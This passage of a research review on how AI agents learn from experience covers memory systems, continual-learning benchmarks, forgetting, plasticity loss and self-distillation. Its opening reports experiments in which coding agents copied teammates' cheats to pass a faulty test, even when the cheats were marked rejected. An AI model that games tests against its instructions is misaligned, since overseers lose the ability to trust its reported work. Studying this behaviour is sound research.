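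Agents copied cheats less often when the outcome was bad, but most copied them even when the record marked them as rejected. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced cheating from 96 to 68 per cent. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one (34 per cent) still cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations, and the results support both. An "accepted" label may act as permission, which would explain why changing only the label changed behaviour. The cheat also shows agents a way to pass the faulty test, which remains useful after a rejection because no honest code can pass. When agents saw six teammates' honest code fail, with no cheat in view, cheating rose from 0 to 14 per cent. These agents did respond to bad consequences, but by cheating more, because the test failed honest code.

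Good outcomes in context can therefore teach a model to repeat behaviour that its instructions forbid, and bad outcomes only weakly correct this. The effect also occurs when the earlier action is presented as the agent's own, as well as another agent's. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier work, 72 of 84 agents cheated. At the furniture shop, a context full of late refunds followed by thanks could encourage the model to give more late refunds, and marking one as an error might not stop it.

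Explaining the problem reduced cheating more than rejecting the cheat did, provided the explanation came early. When the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, a teammate's message naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite such a warning.

The effect also carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, which began with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first record, 70 per cent cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. The rate fell to 39 per cent when a new agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes.

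## Experiments on memory carried from task to task

The handover in Vaid's last experiment removed bad habits, but a handover can also lose useful lessons. Researchers have therefore built systems in which an agent writes down what it learned from one task and reads those notes before a later one.

### From a finished task to a stored lesson

The model usually writes a lesson in an extra turn after a task ends. The software saves the lesson with an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a new task arrives, the software computes an embedding for the request, finds the stored lessons with the closest embeddings, and copies them into the model's context.

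A memory search may still miss a lesson about counting days from purchase when a customer writes "I've gone off the lamp". Spark, the memory system that Tablan and colleagues tested, therefore stores each lesson with the question that a future agent would be likely to ask. The agent also decides when to search.

In 2023, Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion, an early method in which an agent learns by writing reflections on its failures and using them when it plans again. According to *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025), Reflexion and similar methods build their context for a single interaction, so knowledge doesn't accumulate over the long term.

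In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a system that carries lessons over to different tasks. It stores strategies from successes and warnings from failures, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. A language model judges whether each attempt succeeded by reading the record of it, since the agent isn't told the outcome.

The ReasoningBank paper tested its memory system on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 40.5 per cent of the tasks without memory and 48.8 per cent with ReasoningBank. It completed 42.1 per cent when it stored full records of past attempts, and 44.1 per cent when it stored only routines from successful attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 41.7 per cent without memory, slightly fewer (40.8 per cent) with the success-only routines, and 46.3 per cent with ReasoningBank.

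*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) introduced ACE, a method that maintains a playbook of advice. For every task, the agent makes an attempt, reflects on it and then revises the playbook, a routine that *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes as generation, reflection and curation. The 2026 paper's own method also lets an agent improve the routine itself. In training, it outperformed ACE with about a fifth as many attempts.

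| System | What it stores | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | Reflections on failed attempts | A sign that the attempt failed |
| ReasoningBank | Strategies and warnings | A language model's judgement of the attempt |
| ACE | A playbook, revised after each task | The result of the task, such as a score or an error |
| Spark | When-then rules that many agents can share | A verdict or a correction from outside |

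### The same banking requests, four times over

Tablan and colleagues ran their experiment on 97 customer-service tasks from the banking section of the benchmark τ-bench. The agent has to search about 700 policy documents to find the bank's rules and some of the tools. A task counts as solved if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. The control agent could search all the documents but had no memory, so any improvement over it went beyond what access to the written policy provided.

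Each agent went through four rounds, attempting every task once in each. The memory began empty and filled up as the agent worked.

| Model | Feedback saved to memory | Success rate over all trials | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None (control) | 0.064 | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict only | 0.103 | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict and correction | 0.170 | 32 of 97 |
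| Claude Sonnet 5 | None (control) | 0.248 | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdict and correction | 0.397 | 62 of 97 |

Telling Mistral only whether it was right or wrong raised its success rate to 1.6 times the control's, and giving it corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The timing suggests that memory was responsible. In the first round, the control agent solved 6 tasks, the verdict agent 5 and the correction agent 9. By the fourth, the verdict agent solved 14 and the correction agent 23, while the control had stayed flat. Sonnet went from 26 tasks to 48 with corrections.

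With corrections, Mistral solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the control never solved. With verdicts alone, it solved only 5, because it had to find a right answer by chance before it could save one. The figure of 22 somewhat overstates memory's effect. The published results for each task show that three of the 22 successes came in the first round, before the agent had received a correction for that task. In seven cases, the agent solved the task once and failed it in every later round. The control might also have solved a few of the 84 with four more attempts.

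After passing a task, the Mistral agent was also less likely to pass it again in the next round with corrections (65 per cent) than with verdicts (88 per cent). The control, which had no memory, still repeated 61 per cent of its successes because they were concentrated on a few easy tasks. Sonnet's figures are more convincing evidence that corrections help an agent repeat its successes, at 83 per cent with corrections and 70 per cent for its control.

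Since later rounds repeated the same tasks, the agent mostly had to recognise a situation it had already seen and apply an answer that someone had given it. This took more than copying, because the simulated customer's wording varied and the agent stored general rules without names or account numbers. But there is no sign that lessons helped with different tasks. By the end of the first round, the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet first-round success was about the same as the control's. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task depends on its own rule.

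ReasoningBank provides better evidence that lessons can carry over between tasks, since its agents learned from a stream of different tasks. A shop that gets the same kind of late refund request every week would benefit even if its agent could apply lessons only to similar tasks.

The experiment has other limits. Each condition ran only once. The verdicts and corrections were always right, whereas feedback in real use can be misleading, as when a customer thanks the model for a mistaken refund. The researchers also have a commercial stake in the result, though they have released their data and test software.

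### Passing notes to another model

In Tablan and colleagues' experiments, each model also improved when it could read, but not add to, the notes that the other had built up from corrections. Mistral's success rate rose from 0.064 to 0.289 with Sonnet's notes, compared with 0.170 with its own. Sonnet's rose from 0.248 to 0.314 with notes from the much weaker Mistral.

When a developer retires the furniture shop's model, the agent's notes can move to the successor, but changes to the old model's weights would not. However, Tablan and colleagues cite a 2026 study, MemCollab, in which one model's memory sometimes made another perform worse than with no memory, because the notes included shortcuts that worked only for the model that wrote them.

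A new model can also damage the notes if it takes over maintaining them. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) replaced the model behind each of ten memory systems after 30 of 50 sessions. Systems that stored separate passages or items and searched them lost almost nothing. One system kept rewriting its whole memory to fit a word limit. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over these notes from the older Haiku 4.5, it condensed them more aggressively, and the share of stored facts that survived to the end fell by 64 percentage points.

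### Raw history against organised notes

An agent could also skip the note-writing and keep the full record of its earlier tasks in context. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared this simple approach with several memory systems. They designed six series of tasks in which earlier work reveals something useful for later work that the model couldn't have known beforehand:

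- **Database exploration:** 40 questions about a database with confusing names, which change halfway through.
- **Spectrum monitoring:** 90 radio scans from which the agent has to map the channels in use, including those that are temporarily silent.
- **Codebase adaptation:** 19 tasks in software that the agent gets to know as it works.
- **Cohort studies:** 20 clinical studies, each measuring only some of the factors that affect patients' survival.
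- **Poker:** 120 rounds against opponents with weaknesses to exploit.
- **Sales prediction:** 12 rounds of forecasting furniture sales in several cities.

A strong model can score well on such tasks without learning anything, so the researchers also ran each system without its memory. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement it had achieved:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

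In the database series, for example, the agent may use up to 15 queries per question, and its score is the fraction it leaves unused. Claude Code averaged 0.551 with its history and 0.205 without it. Its gain was (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205), or 43.6 per cent.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its raw history had the best result across all six series, at 25.4 per cent. The table gives the average gain for the two models tested with the most memory designs.

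| What the agent carries forward | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 25.4 | 20.1 |
| History that a coding agent condenses when it gets long | 23.9 | 14.6 |
| Items that the memory system Mem0 extracts and searches | not tested | 20.2 |
| A notepad that the model edits | 18.2 | 7.8 |
| ACE's playbook | not tested | 8.6 |

ACE was also the most expensive system, at $62.80 for a full run, compared with $18.40 for GPT-5.4 with its raw history. Asawa and colleagues conclude that raw history works better than dedicated memory. Their results support this for the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 did as well as raw history when both used GPT-5.4.

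The ranking also varied by task. In spectrum monitoring, GPT-5.4's raw history added 26.4 points over the 90 scans, while ACE added almost nothing. In codebase adaptation, GPT-5.4 got its highest score with ACE and its largest gain with Mem0. Memory could also hurt performance, as in poker, where Sonnet won about 317 without memory, 340 with its full history and 115 with a notepad.

With raw history, an agent doesn't have to guess what will matter later, but this works only while the history fits in the context window. The longest series had 120 short rounds. After six months of office work, an agent would probably have to condense or search its history.

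### A ladder of professional assignments

The *Continual Learning Exam* uses longer and more realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in one job. In one task, an engineer's team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes that affect the team's chips, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, gets the patched design through a security review and then writes a notice for customers. Each assignment builds on the earlier ones, and the agent must pass each one before attempting the next. To pass, it must meet every requirement on a list that averages 27 items.

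The CLE Team tested 17 combinations of a model and the agent software around it, with the weights frozen. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 42.2 per cent of the 600 assignments with one submission each and 47.7 per cent when it could revise a failed submission after feedback. It completed all five assignments in only 28 of the 120 tasks. Among models from other developers, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best with 33.7 per cent, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, both running in OpenAI's Codex, with 33.2 per cent.

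These scores measure how well agents do the work, but not how much they learn from it. None of the runs erased the agent's memory between tasks for comparison, and the CLE Team says such a test would be needed to isolate the effect of memory. An agent's files also carry over from one assignment to the next, so it can build on earlier work without learning from it.

With revisions allowed, the typical system passed the second assignment in 55 per cent of the tasks where it had passed the first, and the fifth in 80 per cent of those where it had passed the fourth. This rise does not show that the system was learning, because most of the tasks it found hard had dropped out by the fifth assignment.

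The software around the model made a large difference. Averaged over the same six models, the agent program Hermes-Agent passed 28.2 per cent of assignments with revisions, and OpenClaw passed 16.8 per cent. Better memory may explain part of the gap, but the two programs also differ in other ways.

### Wrong lessons and overreactions

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can store its own reflections and later retrieve them as if they were facts. Results and corrections from outside are therefore stronger evidence of learning. ReasoningBank runs this risk because a model judges each attempt without knowing the right answer. If it read the conversation about the lamp, it might take the customer's thanks as proof of success and save the mistaken refund as a good strategy. ReasoningBank's basic design only adds new lessons to the old ones, so it would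 not remove the mistake.

Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to early mistakes despite feedback. They also found the opposite problem in the sales series, where an agent let the latest result outweigh years of earlier sales. After one round, the agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After the next round, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of 16 per cent a year, reaching 580 by 2040.

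Correct notes don't help if the agent doesn't see that they apply. In the fifteenth clinical study, an agent had to estimate survival for 28 groups of patients defined by factors the study hadn't measured. It had useful evidence from earlier studies, but it dismissed the groups as irrelevant and gave them all the same estimates.

### How stored facts get lost

Zhu and colleagues measured more basic failures with a benchmark called AgingBench. They placed facts in conversations spread over 50 sessions and asked the agent about them at intervals. Some facts never changed, while others were updated later. The table shows results for some of the memory systems, all using GPT-6 Luna. The first column counts facts that had vanished from memory by the end. The second is the drop in accuracy on facts still stored, and the third is how often the agent gave an outdated version of a fact that had changed.

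| Memory system | Facts lost | Accuracy lost on stored facts | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the raw history | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| MemoryOS: extracts items and searches them | 0% | 22 points | 85% |
| Rewrites its notes to fit a limit | 97% | 17 points | 4% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| SimpleMem: extracts items and searches them | 0% | 11 points | 9% |

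**Lessons the search doesn't find.** The first system kept everything, but its search increasingly returned the wrong entries as similar ones accumulated. The agent rarely answered that it didn't have the information. In a version of this test with the older GPT-4o mini, it more and more often gave a value that belonged to someone else. A better model helps little, since it can't use a passage the search never returns.

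Most tests of memory also make the search too easy because their questions name the fact to be found. When Zhu and colleagues instead made requests that depended on the fact without naming it, such as for an email to "my gym", accuracy fell across the systems they tested. The refund agent faces the same difficulty, because no customer will ask which date the 30 days run from.

Old entries can conflict with new ones. Suppose that in March the shop starts counting from delivery. A memory that keeps both rules may return the old one, as MemoryOS often did with changed facts. Constantly rewriting the memory largely avoids this but loses other facts. Even with the full history in context, models struggled to tell how many times a fact had changed or what it had been before.

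Neither problem is inevitable. When GPT-4o mini managed its own notes, it lost 76 per cent of the facts and gave outdated answers half the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 1 per cent of the facts and gave outdated answers 4 per cent of the time. However, the 50 sessions totalled only about 122,000 tokens, and the questions tested whether an agent remembered what it had been told, not whether it had learned from its mistakes.

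Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, put thousands of facts about drugs into Claude Sonnet 4.5's context. It answered questions about them almost perfectly with up to 7,000 facts, which nearly filled its context window. They then had Claude condense 2,000 facts into a summary about a thirty-seventh as long. Afterwards, it could answer only 8 of 20 questions, though it said so when it didn't know.

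The exact loss is uncertain. In another of their tests, Sonnet 4.5 answered no questions correctly after its text was compressed to a fifth of its length, which is hard to reconcile with 40 per cent after much heavier compression. All four models in that test answered fewer than half the questions correctly at that level of compression. A summary of a real conversation should lose less, because conversations contain more repetition than a list of drug measurements.

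Instructions can also disappear unnoticed when a model summarises a conversation. Zahn and Chana placed 20 unusual requirements in a long conversation about a software project, such as retrying a failed operation seven times instead of the usual three. Claude then summarised the conversation three times, continuing to work between summaries. On average, 91 per cent of the requirements remained after the first summary, 62 per cent after the second and 46 per cent after the third. Claude gave no warning that any were missing and used common defaults instead. A shop's rule about which date to count from is easy to lose this way, because an agent that has forgotten it can still give a plausible answer.

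Zahn and Chana propose storing each fact as a separate record that software can look up by an exact label. Recall was perfect in their main tests and 80 per cent when users phrased their questions unusually. This method would suit the shop's 30-day rule, but it seems harder to label a lesson about judgement, such as when a vague complaint is really a request for a refund.

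## Experiments that write experience into the weights

An agent that stored its lessons in its weights wouldn't have to search for them or risk losing them in a summary. The obvious way to build one is to take a training step after every mistake. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers could do this today, but that updating a whole model on a single example damages what it has already learned.

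### Why one correction spoils other answers

Suppose a tiny model scores refund requests, where 1 means pay and 0 means refuse. It has two inputs. The first is 1 if the goods arrived within the last 30 days, and the second is 1 if the customer bought them more than 30 days ago. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. With weights of (1, 0), the score depends only on the delivery date. The model wrongly gives the lamp, with inputs (1, 1), a score of 1. It correctly gives the same score to a chair that a customer bought and received last week, with inputs (1, 0).

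A step of gradient descent on the lamp changes each weight *w* to

w − α × (score − correct score) × input

where α is the step size. With α = 0.5, both weights fall by 0.5, to (0.5, −0.5). The lamp now scores 0, as it should, but the chair's score has dropped to 0.5. Weights of (1, −1) would have got both right, so the model had room for both cases. The step missed that solution because the two cases share a weight and the step took only the lamp into account.

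A language model's abilities share billions of weights, so a change that suits one example can damage other abilities. Developers limit this damage by averaging over many examples at each step, so that changes suiting only one example largely cancel out. Cursor can do this with data from its many users, but Javed pointed out that most agents have only a single stream of experience. The furniture shop's agent, for example, might get one correction a week.

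The chair's lower score is a small case of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new tasks makes a network worse at old ones. Long training can also cause loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new. Either problem can occur without the other.

### Networks that stop learning

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues including Sutton, is the best-known demonstration of loss of plasticity. It took 1,000 kinds of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and paired them to make thousands of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, a network went through 1,200 pictures 250 times and then sorted 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder, and each test covered only the current task, so neither difficulty nor forgetting could explain a falling score.

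With ordinary training, networks got up to 88 per cent right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The same pattern appeared with many network designs and training settings.

In another test, a larger network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still training on the old pictures. At first, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, so its earlier learning was helping. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and at 100 its accuracy was 5 per cent lower.

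The worst failure came in reinforcement learning, where a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk using PPO, an algorithm that developers have also used to train language models on human feedback. When the floor's friction changed every 2 million time steps, the robot walked worse and worse. Even with constant friction, it improved for only about 3 million steps, and after 20 million it failed every episode. This can happen in an unchanging environment because an agent's behaviour changes as it learns, which changes the data it learns from.

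In the failing networks, many units (artificial neurons) had become almost permanently inactive, and others had become similar to each other. A new network starts with random weights, so its units respond to different things, and training can build on the useful units. Training had removed that variety from the failing networks.

### The cure that Sutton and Javed propose

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". The first part of his cure is a separate step size for each weight. In a large network, most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would change only a few of them. In the refund example, a step size of 0 for the first weight and 1 for the second would turn (1, 0) into (1, −1), which gives both the lamp and the chair the right score. These step sizes were easy to choose because both right answers were known. Sutton wants the network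 to learn both its weights and its step sizes from experience.

The second part is continual backpropagation, which restores variety by replacing units that do little. For each unit, the algorithm keeps a running measure of usefulness, *u*:

u ← 0.99 u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w_out|

Here *h* is the unit's output, and Σ|w_out| is the total size of the weights on its outgoing connections. A unit has a low *u* if it is rarely active or if the next layer gives its output little weight. Periodically, the algorithm picks the least useful unit in a layer and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. The new unit may then become useful through ordinary training. Since its *u* also starts at zero, the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates.

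The replacements can be very rare. In the test with 100 kinds of object, the algorithm replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates, which removed the loss of plasticity entirely. Continual backpropagation also did best on the paired ImageNet tasks, where the researchers followed it for 5,000 tasks, though a standard penalty on large weights was enough to keep a network learning on that problem. The robot did best when continual backpropagation was combined with the weight penalty.

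These experiments support only half of the proposed solution. They show that continual backpropagation preserves the ability to learn. But they did not test learned step sizes, and the network that learned 100 kinds of object kept training on the old pictures, so they can't show that an agent with a single stream of experience would remember its earlier work.

### Evidence from language models

Dohare and colleagues did not study large language models, because a single training run would have cost millions of dollars. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports experiments on smaller GPT-style models, with 5 million to 314 million weights, trained on a series of languages. The researchers measured plasticity by how well each model could still learn from Vietnamese text, and models of every size eventually got worse. Larger models kept their plasticity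 longer, but that time grew more slowly than model size. Plasticity also declined when the mix of languages stayed the same throughout training.

The largest of these models is about a twenty-fifth the size of Qwen3-8B, an open model common in such research, so the trend may not hold for the models people use. Plasticity loss also may not appear over a small number of tasks, so the trend may matter little to a shop that makes a few dozen corrections.

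Access to past examples might prevent loss of plasticity. In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), a small transformer that received stored examples with each new input kept improving over a long series of changing regression problems, while an ordinary network lost plasticity on the same problems. But the transformer had none of the usual feed-forward layers, which hold many of a language model's weights.

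Liu and colleagues found that a language model can keep its old knowledge while getting worse at learning new facts. They taught a model six sets of facts in sequence. Mixing some earlier material into each new round of training raised the share of the first set that the model retained from 19.3 to 84.8 per cent. In a longer procedure with a model of 8 billion weights, recall of every earlier set ended at 92.8 per cent or more of its original level. Yet the model's recall of newly taught facts fell from 76 per cent for the first set to 38 per cent for the last in one run, and from 82 to 45 per cent in another. Part of the decline may be specific to their method, which limits how much each weight can change.

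Javed thinks a model must train with the new algorithms from the start, but in August 2026 a language model trained this way was still a plan. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, tried something similar with an existing model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After reading a passage, the model lists up to ten of its own layers, and software then trains only those layers on the passage. To teach the model to choose well, the researchers gave each choice the reward

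(accuracy on the new passage) − λ × (average loss of accuracy on earlier passages)

where λ sets how heavily forgetting counts. After two rounds of practice with 50 passages each, the model learned more from new passages, and retained more of the old ones, than it did with ordinary training on one passage after another. Choosing whole layers is much cruder than giving every weight its own step size. Still, an already trained model learned something about where to put new knowledge, which counts against the strictest version of Javed's view. It learned only from passages of text, though, not from the results of anything it did.

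### Online Experiential Learning

A method from Microsoft Research does start from the model's own actions. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, combine the written lessons of a memory system with training. One round goes as follows:

1. The deployed model attempts a series of tasks, and software records its actions and the responses.
2. The model reads these records one by one, along with the lessons it has written so far, and adds new ones. It repeats the process ten times with different random choices, which produces ten sets of lessons.
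3. The model attempts more tasks. Software cuts these records off at each point where the model had to act.
4. From each cut-off point, the model writes a new response without seeing any lessons. A frozen copy of it, the teacher, has a set of lessons in its context and computes its own probabilities for each token of that response.
5. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's.
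6. The updated model returns to use, and a new round begins.

The aim is for the model to act without the lessons as it would have acted with them. Training one model to match another's outputs is called distillation, and this version is on-policy because the model trains on responses it wrote itself. The loss that training reduces is

L(θ) = E[ (1/|y|) Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | e, x, y_<t) ) ]

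where *x* is the record up to the cut-off point, *e* is a set of lessons, *y* is the response, |y| is its length in tokens, and y_<t is the part before token *t*. E averages over records, lessons and responses. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

Suppose the shop's agent counts from the purchase date with probability 0.25 without the rule in its context and 0.9 with it. The divergence is 0.25 log(0.25/0.9) + 0.75 log(0.75/0.1), or about 1.19. It falls to zero once the agent counts from the purchase date 90 per cent of the time without the rule. Training can therefore improve the agent even if every recorded attempt failed, whereas a group of identical failures gives GRPO no training signal.

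Dong and colleagues tested the method on two text-based games without telling the models the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid while avoiding two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target on a six-by-six grid. After each move, the game reports what happened, for example that the player hit a wall. The models were Qwen3 versions with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of games won on 128 new maps, averaged over ten runs.

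| Model and game | No lessons | Lessons in context | Lessons trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Sokoban | 7.5 | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 7.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |

Later rounds improved the results further. By the third round, Qwen3-1.7B's responses in Frozen Lake were about 30 per cent shorter than at the start. Its score on a separate test of following instructions stayed close to its original level, but clearly fell when the researchers instead trained the model on responses the teacher had written.

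The gains depended on the written lessons. When the teacher had raw records of past games in its context instead, training raised the Sokoban score only from 7.5 to 7.8. The lessons also worked best when they came from the model's own games. Qwen3-1.7B reached only 22.7 per cent in Frozen Lake with lessons from the larger Qwen3-4B. A small model may have trouble using advice that suits a larger one, though in Tablan and colleagues' bank, Mistral did better with a stronger model's notes than with its own.

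This is learning from outcomes, and the change persists because each round starts from the weights updated in the last. The model gets no reward or explanation of its mistakes, so it has to infer why it lost. But the games are tiny, the deployment was simulated, and each round of training used 1,280 or 6,400 samples of play. A furniture shop would take years to produce that many late refunds. The lessons also aren't checked before they enter the weights, so a wrong lesson drawn from a customer's thanks would be trained in too.

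### Twenty facts, one at a time

The shop's corrections would arrive one at a time, over months. In July 2026, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues tested a simple version of this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and taught twenty of them to Qwen3-4B in sequence, starting the training on each fact from the weights left by the previous one. After the last fact, they asked the model new questions about the first nineteen. Some of these required using a fact, such as how to make solid Zorvathine liquid.

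| How the researchers taught every fact | Correct answers about the first 19 facts |
|---|---|
| The same statement, repeated in two formats | 1% |
| Distillation, using the teacher's answers | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, two versions | 27% and 31% |
| 24 varied examples, such as rewordings and consequences | 46% |

The teacher in the distillation tests was the same model with the fact in its instructions.

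To find out why varied examples helped, the researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others. The model later answered 8 to 9 per cent of questions about the first fact correctly if they had taught the ten with repeated statements, and 44 to 48 per cent if they had used varied examples. How they had taught the first fact made no clear difference. Whether a model retains a fact therefore depends on how people teach it later ones.

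Forgotten facts also left traces. In 54 cases, the model had learned a fact from repeated statements but later failed every question about it. In the typical case, the statement still kept 69 per cent of the log-probability it had gained in training. Most of the wrong answers contained something from a later fact. Later training may therefore have blocked access to the earlier facts without erasing them, although O'Neill and colleagues regard this evidence as indirect.

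The training also made the model worse at tasks unrelated to the twenty facts. Even with varied examples, its score on a mixed test of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting fell from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent. If a shop taught its agent twenty rules this way, the agent could forget half of them and get worse at other tasks.

The test may be harsher than real use. Most of the facts contradicted what the model already knew, such as a claim that a metal melts in the cold, whereas a fact learned in real use, such as a rule about refund dates, may contradict nothing. Training on one repeated sentence also changed the weights more than training on varied examples, so the varied examples may have worked better partly because they changed the weights less. The model learned only from statements it was given, so the test involved no actions or outcomes.

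### Self-distillation from examples and from errors

The distillation methods so far use a teacher that is the same model with extra text in its context, and the content of that text determines what the model can learn from. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the extra text is an expert's answer to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) presents self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which uses feedback on the model's own attempt. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) developed a third approach, which trains the model without a teacher to predict the text it is currently reading.

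| Method | What drives the update | Does the change last? | Does it learn from outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDFT | An expert's answers | Yes, through training on later skills | No |
| SDPO | Error messages, failed tests and the model's own successes | Yes, when developers use it in ordinary training | Yes |
| End-to-end test-time training | Errors in predicting the next token | Only until the text ends | No |

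Shenfeld and colleagues' method resists forgetting because it changes the model less than ordinary fine-tuning does. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the expert's exact words, including incidental ones. In SDFT, the model writes its own answer, and the teacher, which is given the expert's answer, shifts the model's probabilities. In a test of choosing the right software tool, a model with 7 billion weights solved 42 per cent of the tasks unaided and all of them when shown the expert's answer. The teacher's behaviour also differed from the original model's only about half as much as an ordinarily fine-tuned model's did.

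The researchers then taught the same model science questions, tool use and medical reasoning, one after another. With SDFT, it kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training moved on. In a separate test, they trained the model on articles about natural disasters that had happened after its original training data ended. It answered 89 per cent of questions fully correctly after SDFT, compared with 80 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning.

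O'Neill and colleagues got poorer results with on-policy distillation, but they taught single facts, while Shenfeld and colleagues trained on a whole dataset for each skill, so the results don't contradict each other. Self-distillation seems to protect old abilities when there are plenty of examples, which a shop with only one correction can't provide.

SDFT also requires a model that learns well from its context. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it did worse on a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better with 7 billion and 7 points better with 14 billion. It took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and some forgetting remained. The model could also copy phrases from its teacher that didn't fit, such as beginning an answer with "Based on the text" when there was no text.

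SDPO comes closer to learning from a mistake. In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to *n*. The model's code includes *n* itself, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The model then recomputes its probabilities for the code it has already written, with this feedback in its context. Most tokens are about as likely as before, but the part that made the range too long is now much less likely. Each token *y_t* in the answer *y* to question *x* gets its own advantage:

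A_t = log [ π(y_t | x, f, y_<t) / π(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

where *f* is the feedback. If the feedback cuts a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.1, its advantage is about −2.1, while a token whose probability doesn't change gets 0. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage. It also needs several attempts to compare, whereas SDPO can learn from one attempt if the feedback is informative. With the accountant's explanation as feedback, training could make counting from the delivery date less likely and leave the agent's greeting alone.

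On 131 competitive programming problems, training with SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 per cent for GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. The model's average score on other tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4, a slightly smaller drop than with GRPO. As with SDFT, small models gained little, and one with 1.5 billion weights did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

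In both methods, the teacher improves along with the model, but it has to change slowly. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains that SDFT's teacher uses a running average of the model's weights to keep the training target from changing too quickly. When Hübotter and colleagues gave the teacher the model's latest weights at every step, training eventually broke down. The same could happen to an agent that grades itself with weights it has just changed.

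### Changing the weights in the middle of a task

Hübotter and colleagues also used SDPO to keep changing a model's weights while it worked on a single problem. They chose nine programming problems so hard that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3 per cent chance of solving one within 64 attempts. With up to 2,750 attempts, updating the weights led to a solution in 53.2 per cent of runs, compared with 41.5 per cent for independent attempts and 35.6 per cent when the model saw its earlier feedback in context.

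One problem was solved only with the weight updates, after 321 attempts. Until then, the model had learned entirely from failures, since it had no correct solution to copy. Putting one round of feedback in its context was rarely enough, because the teacher itself never succeeded at first on 78 per cent of the hard problems. Many small corrections, each based on what had just gone wrong, eventually led to a solution.

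This experiment comes closest to the agent Sutton describes, but the model needed a detailed error report after every attempt and the chance to try the same problem hundreds of times. It made 16 attempts before each update. Smaller batches of attempts helped it improve sooner, while larger ones kept the updates stable for longer. The researchers measured how quickly the model found a solution, but not whether the specialised weights were still good for other work.

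Tandon and colleagues' method updates the weights during a task. Roughly every 1,000 tokens, the model takes a gradient descent step to improve its predictions of the text it has just read. Updating after every token proved unstable, because a single unusual token could cause a huge change. To save computation, the method changes only some layers in the last quarter of the network. To limit forgetting, it pairs each of these with a fixed layer that preserves what the model learned in pretraining.

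The starting weights need special training. For each training text, the researchers let the model update itself as it read, then adjusted the starting weights so that it would predict better with those updates. In a small demonstration using models without attention, updating helped little unless the model had been trained this way. With that training, the model did almost as well as one with full attention. This supports Javed's belief that a model should learn how to learn during its original training.

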